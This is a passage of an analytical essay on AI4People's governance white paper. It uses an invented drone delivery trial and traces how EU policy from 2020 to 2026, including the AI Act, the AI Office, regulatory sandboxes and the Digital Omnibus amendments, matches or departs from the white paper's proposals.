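An invented example shows how the tools could fit together, since the white paper does not work through a case. In it, a company wants to deliver medicines by drone in a suburb. The existing principles and legal schemes include EU aviation law for the flights and the GDPR for any pictures of people in their gardens. Engineers at an innovation hub help the company test its drone. The company then proposes an innovation deal, arguing that its collision sensors protect the public better than a rule that keeps drones within the pilot's sight.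 The aviation authority is not convinced, but it opens a six-month sandbox for daylight flights only and requires the company to buy insurance.

Before the first flight, the company carries out an impact assessment and a laboratory checks the drone against a safety standard. The drone blurs faces automatically and cannot fly over the school, both examples of compliance by design. The company and the authority use a shared ontology, so "near miss" means the same thing in both sets of records, and a computing architecture compares each flight with the permitted routes. Monitoring reveals more near misses than expected in high winds. A resident with a broken greenhouse claims compensation through online dispute resolution. The EU agency advises the authorities and passes the results on to other countries.

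All eleven tools have a use in this trial, but the toolbox contains no rule for some difficult decisions. The aviation authority may want to keep the video of near misses while the data protection authority wants the company to delete it. Renda notes a similar conflict between data minimisation and experiments with new technology. The white paper does not say whether the agency could overrule another authority. Someone also has to decide how many near misses should end the trial.

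### Where the model stands between law and self-regulation

AI4People places its model between co-regulation and self-regulation, which is hard to reconcile with a new EU agency. The P2B Regulation is also hard to reconcile with this position, because the white paper's definitions chapter calls it a good example of co-regulation.

A scale by the internet law scholar Chris Marsden, which both Renda and Pagallo and colleagues cite, shows the difficulty. It ranks arrangements from 0 to 11 by how much government is involved. Self-regulation covers levels 0 to 8 and co-regulation begins at 9, so there is no level between them. The video game rating system PEGI, which AI4People treats as self-regulation, is already at level 7 because public authorities gave it a formal policy role. At level 11, government imposes an independent body with a stakeholder forum and funds it through a tax or levy. An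 EU agency working with AI4People's observatory could end up close to level 11.

"On Good AI Governance" says that its coordination mechanisms can operate alongside top-down intervention, so the position between co-regulation and self-regulation may describe only those mechanisms. That reading would remove the contradiction, but the label would then cover the debates, benchmarks and incentives without covering most of the power to make anyone comply.

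### Choosing between the tools

The S.M.A.R.T. model neither puts measures in order nor sets a trigger for stronger ones, so it gives regulators less help in deciding which tool to use than some other approaches do. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes an older school known as "smart regulation", which arranges measures in a pyramid. Regulators move up to stronger measures as needed, and can also draw on pressure from other groups in society. Under a risk-based model, regulators put more resources where the risk is higher. Even Renda's proposal has a trigger for stronger measures, though a vague one.

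Pagallo and colleagues answer that they aim to find the right "level of abstraction", meaning the features of a subject that an analysis should examine. They do not assess whether a given model would solve the problems of AI or data protection. Regulators would fill in the details for each sector. This is a fair defence of a theoretical article, but a weaker one of the white paper, whose abstract offers governments and businesses a toolbox to use "immediately and efficiently".

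The 2022 extension is meant to make the approach more practical. Pompeu Casanovas, who co-wrote the white paper and the companion article, concedes with his new co-authors that the white paper took the meaning of "legal governance" for granted. They add an "inside-out" approach, in which compliance checks begin within the technical system as data passes through it. Outside controls come next, with the courts as the last resort. People still have to interpret the law beforehand and monitor the results.

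"On Good AI Governance" also distinguishes driving systems, the legal instruments that steer conduct, from enabling systems, which help people act for themselves. Its example of an enabling system is online dispute resolution, which it notes has widened access to justice with little or no government intervention. In the drone trial, the flight limits would be part of a driving system and the resident's complaint service an enabling one.

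Casanovas and colleagues want to measure whether such systems comply with the law, which could eventually let regulators compare tools by their results. They acknowledge that researchers still need to find suitable metrics and ways to validate the systems. They accept that full compliance is not always possible and propose using accepted thresholds, but they do not say who should set them. In the drone trial, the authorities would still have to decide how many near misses to allow.

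## What the European Union did with these ideas, 2020 to 2026

AI4People based its next project on its view that rules for AI depend on the field in which people use it. In 2020 it set up seven committees, for the automotive industry, banking and finance, energy, healthcare, insurance, legal services, and media and technology. They first met at the European Parliament that March. Atomium-EISMD wanted their work to lead to "common, internationally recognized, industry-specific frameworks". According to Atomium-EISMD's *AI4People Summit*, the committees started from the seven requirements in the Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines. They assessed what these requirements would mean for each industry and suggested practical steps for companies.

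The seven frameworks are in tension with one argument in "On Good AI Governance". Pagallo and his co-authors doubted that a GDPR-style law would suit AI, partly because no single list of enforceable principles covered every field. A few months later, the committees took a single list and worked out what it meant for a carmaker and for an insurer. The GDPR expects hospitals and shops to do much the same with its six principles. However, a list can be useful as guidance and still be too vague to enforce.

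Dividing the subject by industry also leaves gaps. A bank, a hospital and an energy company may all buy the same recruitment software, and the seven industries do not include policing, border control or schools.

### One law for all sectors

The EU chose a single regulation, the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Mostly disclosure rules apply to chatbots and AI-generated images, and many other systems are subject to almost no new obligations. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate duties.

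A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside certification, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in an annex. The listed uses include recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and migration. The annex lists uses rather than industries, so the same duties apply to recruitment software in a bank and in a hospital.

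The duties are broad. A provider must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised. For general-purpose models, codes of practice supply the detail but have less legal force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It confirms that following a code does not create a presumption of compliance.

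The bans are top-down law in the white paper's sense, since they carry fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The high-risk rules are closer to co-regulation. Legislators set the requirements, private experts help to write the standards, companies largely choose how to meet them, and authorities supervise. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require a check by an outside body. Providers of recruitment or exam-marking software assess their own products and must be able to show the results. This closely resembles the GDPR's accountability principle, the model that AI4People thought unsuited to AI.

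Two of AI4People's four reasons for that judgement no longer apply. The Act sets enforceable requirements across many fields and covers health, safety and fundamental rights beyond data protection.

The argument about context has lasted better. For cars, drones and some other products, the Act leaves most of the high-risk duties to sector laws, which must eventually include matching requirements. In 2026 the EU moved machinery into the same category, and the Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. By August 2027 it must also specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that companies don't have to meet the same requirement twice. The EU still has one law for AI, but that law has become more sectoral since its adoption.

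The remaining reason was that companies' arrangements for governing AI were immature. Events support this concern, although public bodies were unprepared too. CEN and CENELEC did not deliver the standards by August 2025, and many national authorities were also late. The EU said these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. The system relies on companies to prove compliance, but in 2026 most of the agreed methods for doing so were still missing.

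### From an oversight agency to the AI Office

AI4People asked for an EU agency that would supervise AI products and help existing regulators. The Commission's 2021 proposal included only a board of national representatives, not an agency. In 2023 the European Parliament called for an independent AI Office with its own legal personality. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research body, supported a central office that could monitor developments, coordinate cases across borders and take part in inspections. The current AI Office is part of the Commission, which created it in early 2024.

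The AI Office's powers have grown quickly. The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Union has also made the Office the sole supervisor of two groups of AI systems. The first consists of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as a model developer's own chatbot. This group has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts, and systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The second consists of AI within very large online platforms and search engines.

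The Omnibus sets out the Office's powers in detail, which the white paper did not do for its agency. Officials can enter business premises, copy or seal records, question staff, and order a company to explain its system. They can also withdraw a system from the market and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate.

The Office is less like the "meta-regulator" that AI4People described. Where it has exclusive powers, it replaces national authorities instead of helping them. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months, but it may decline if it gives reasons. It is also less independent than Parliament wanted, because the Commission both enforces the Act and encourages European companies to use AI. The Court of Justice can review fines, but this does more to protect companies from excessive enforcement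 than to protect the public from insufficient enforcement.

Staffing may matter as much as legal powers. The amended Act promises the Office "adequate resources" and calls for permanent staff with technical expertise, which is close to what AI4People meant by technologically savvy oversight. The funding depends on the EU's ordinary budget procedure, so the Act guarantees no particular sum.

### Test zones and sandboxes

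The Act's regulatory sandboxes are a clear counterpart to AI4People's special zones. Each member state must have at least one, alone or jointly with others. The European Union has extended the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The AI Office may also open a sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

These sandboxes relax the law less than the "deregulated" zones that AI4People had in mind. A company and an authority agree on a plan with safeguards, and data protection authorities take part if the system uses personal data. A company that follows the plan in good faith avoids fines but remains liable if the test injures someone. National authorities must publish annual reports on results and incidents so that other regulators can learn from the tests.

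A new article in the Omnibus comes closer to the Japanese model by letting member states authorise real-world tests of AI in cars, drones and similar products outside any sandbox. Authorities must remove practical obstacles, including those to using public infrastructure. The article also requires a testing plan, clear accountability and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. But member states may choose not to allow these tests at all, so a carmaker could be able to test in one country but not in another.

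### The observatory, education and smaller proposals

Several European bodies each do part of what AI4People wanted from a single observatory. The AI Office monitors the market with advice from a scientific panel, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board brings national governments together. An advisory forum represents companies and civil society, and the Apply AI Alliance hosts wider discussion.

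The Act adds the reporting duty that AI4People's observatory lacked. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents. Providers that the AI Office supervises report to the Office, which passes the information to national authorities. Reports will probably remain scarce for some time, because the rules defining high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

The Act covers only the workplace part of AI4People's proposal on education. From February 2025, organisations that provide or use AI had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff and others who operate it for them had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union weakened this duty in 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development" of literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short course might satisfy the new wording even if staff who took it still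 could not recognise a bad recommendation from the system.

The widened Globalisation Adjustment Fund now does much of what AI4People wanted from a separate AI fund. The CE mark that high-risk systems will carry is a weaker counterpart to user-driven benchmarking. It shows that a product has met the legal minimum but does not help a buyer compare two products that both carry the mark.

### The proposed repeal of the P2B Regulation

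In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the P2B Regulation on online platforms, AI4People's model of adaptable law, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* records. The repeal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a proposed law to simplify the EU's digital rules that is separate from the one on AI. The main reason is that the regulation overlaps with two later laws on platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

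Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands objected to a complete repeal. In their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, they accepted that the EU should deal with the parts that clearly overlap, but warned that abolishing the whole regulation, with only limited and temporary exceptions, would open loopholes in legal protection. The Council of the EU's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus*, still had the repeal in its title.

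The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations with Parliament were still to come. The P2B Regulation therefore remained in force in late 2026.

This outcome is awkward for the white paper's argument. The largest change now proposed to the law it presented as a model of adaptability is repeal, which has to go through the same slow procedure as any other EU law. The history suggests that an adaptable law can become redundant when legislators add broader laws on the same subject. It does not discredit codes of conduct or mediation, which the regulation also used.

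### The Digital Omnibus on AI as adaptable law

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a better test of whether EU law can adjust to events. The Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025, and the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline of 2 August. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the AI rules from the rest of the package so that the new dates would take effect before that deadline. The main date changes were as follows.

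| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National sandboxes in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
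| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Eight months is fast by EU standards, but the Omnibus postponed duties, which is much easier than agreeing on new ones. Its speed is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the EU could tighten the Act's main rules. Liability reform took longer than AI4People estimated. The EU adopted a new product liability directive only in October 2024, and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

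There is a good case for the delay, which can be read as legislators seeing that a rule was not ready and changing it before it did damage. Without standards, a small company making recruitment software would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and in some countries it would have had no authority to ask. The European Union cited the late standards, the missing authorities and the cost of going ahead without them.

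But the evidence concerned the readiness of institutions, not the risks of AI. AI4People wanted the law to change as people learned more about what AI does. The EU did not justify the delay by saying that recruitment or credit-scoring systems had proved safer than expected. Standards organisations and governments missed their deadlines, and the people the rules were meant to protect will wait another 16 months for that protection. Companies also influenced the decision. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, refer to consultations with stakeholders and to the burden of compliance.

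The delay will also have effects after December 2027. High-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and providers can keep selling new copies of the same model. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting the new duties. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The EU maintains that the changes do not reduce protection, but someone rejected by such a tool in 2028 would find that hard to accept.

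The new ban on sexual images is closer to what AI4People had in mind. "Nudification" apps had spread since the Act's adoption, and legislators responded to a harm people could already see. The ban also covers general systems that lack reasonable safeguards, so a developer cannot avoid it just by advertising a different purpose.

The Commission originally proposed a flexible start date for the high-risk rules. They would have applied once the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were available, with a delay of up to 16 months, according to *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026) by SCL, a British society for technology law. Parliament preferred fixed dates because they are more predictable, according to SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026), and the final law has them. Adaptable law therefore has a drawback that the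 white paper hardly considers. A company planning a product two years ahead needs to know which rules will apply, and it cannot know this if the start date depends on an official's future decision. Fixed dates also carry a risk, since the EU will face the same choice again if the standards are still incomplete in late 2027.

### Resemblance and influence

Several of AI4People's proposals resemble what the EU later did, and the forum's successor, the AI4People Institute, claims much of the credit. Its *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) describes the institute's work as "at the origin of the regulatory process that led to the AI Act". Elsewhere the institute credits the 2018 framework in particular, saying that the Commission's expert group adopted it in 2019 and that it "underpins" that process.

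AI4People's 2018 framework contributed to the expert group's 2019 guidelines, although the final version dropped one of the framework's five principles. The guidelines also set out seven requirements, which the expert group developed itself. The AI Act's recitals recall the guidelines and list these requirements, describing them as non-binding.

The claim to be at the origin is harder to defend, and "On Good AI Governance" itself contains some of the evidence against it. The AI4People Institute describes 2018 as a time when "no government had yet addressed this crucial issue", but the 2019 white paper lists a European Parliament resolution from February 2017, an opinion of the EU's Economic and Social Committee from May 2017, and White House workshops on AI policy from 2016.

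These claims concern the 2018 framework, so the case for the 2019 report's influence has to rest on its own proposals. Sandboxes are weak evidence, because AI4People itself cites earlier ones run by financial regulators in Britain and Singapore. The system of standards and conformity checks comes from EU product safety law, which had used it for decades. The oversight body is even weaker evidence, because the Commission's 2021 proposal did not include an agency, as it probably would have if the Commission had been following AI4People. The central office came later, through Parliament's amendments.

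The EU also did not follow the white paper on its main question. AI4People wanted something between co-regulation and self-regulation, but the EU adopted binding duties with large fines. The middle-out approach has continued in academic work, including the 2022 article by Casanovas and colleagues, but that article is not an independent endorsement, because Casanovas co-wrote the white paper. A drafting document that cited the 2019 report for a particular article of the AI Act would be much stronger evidence of influence than any of these resemblances.
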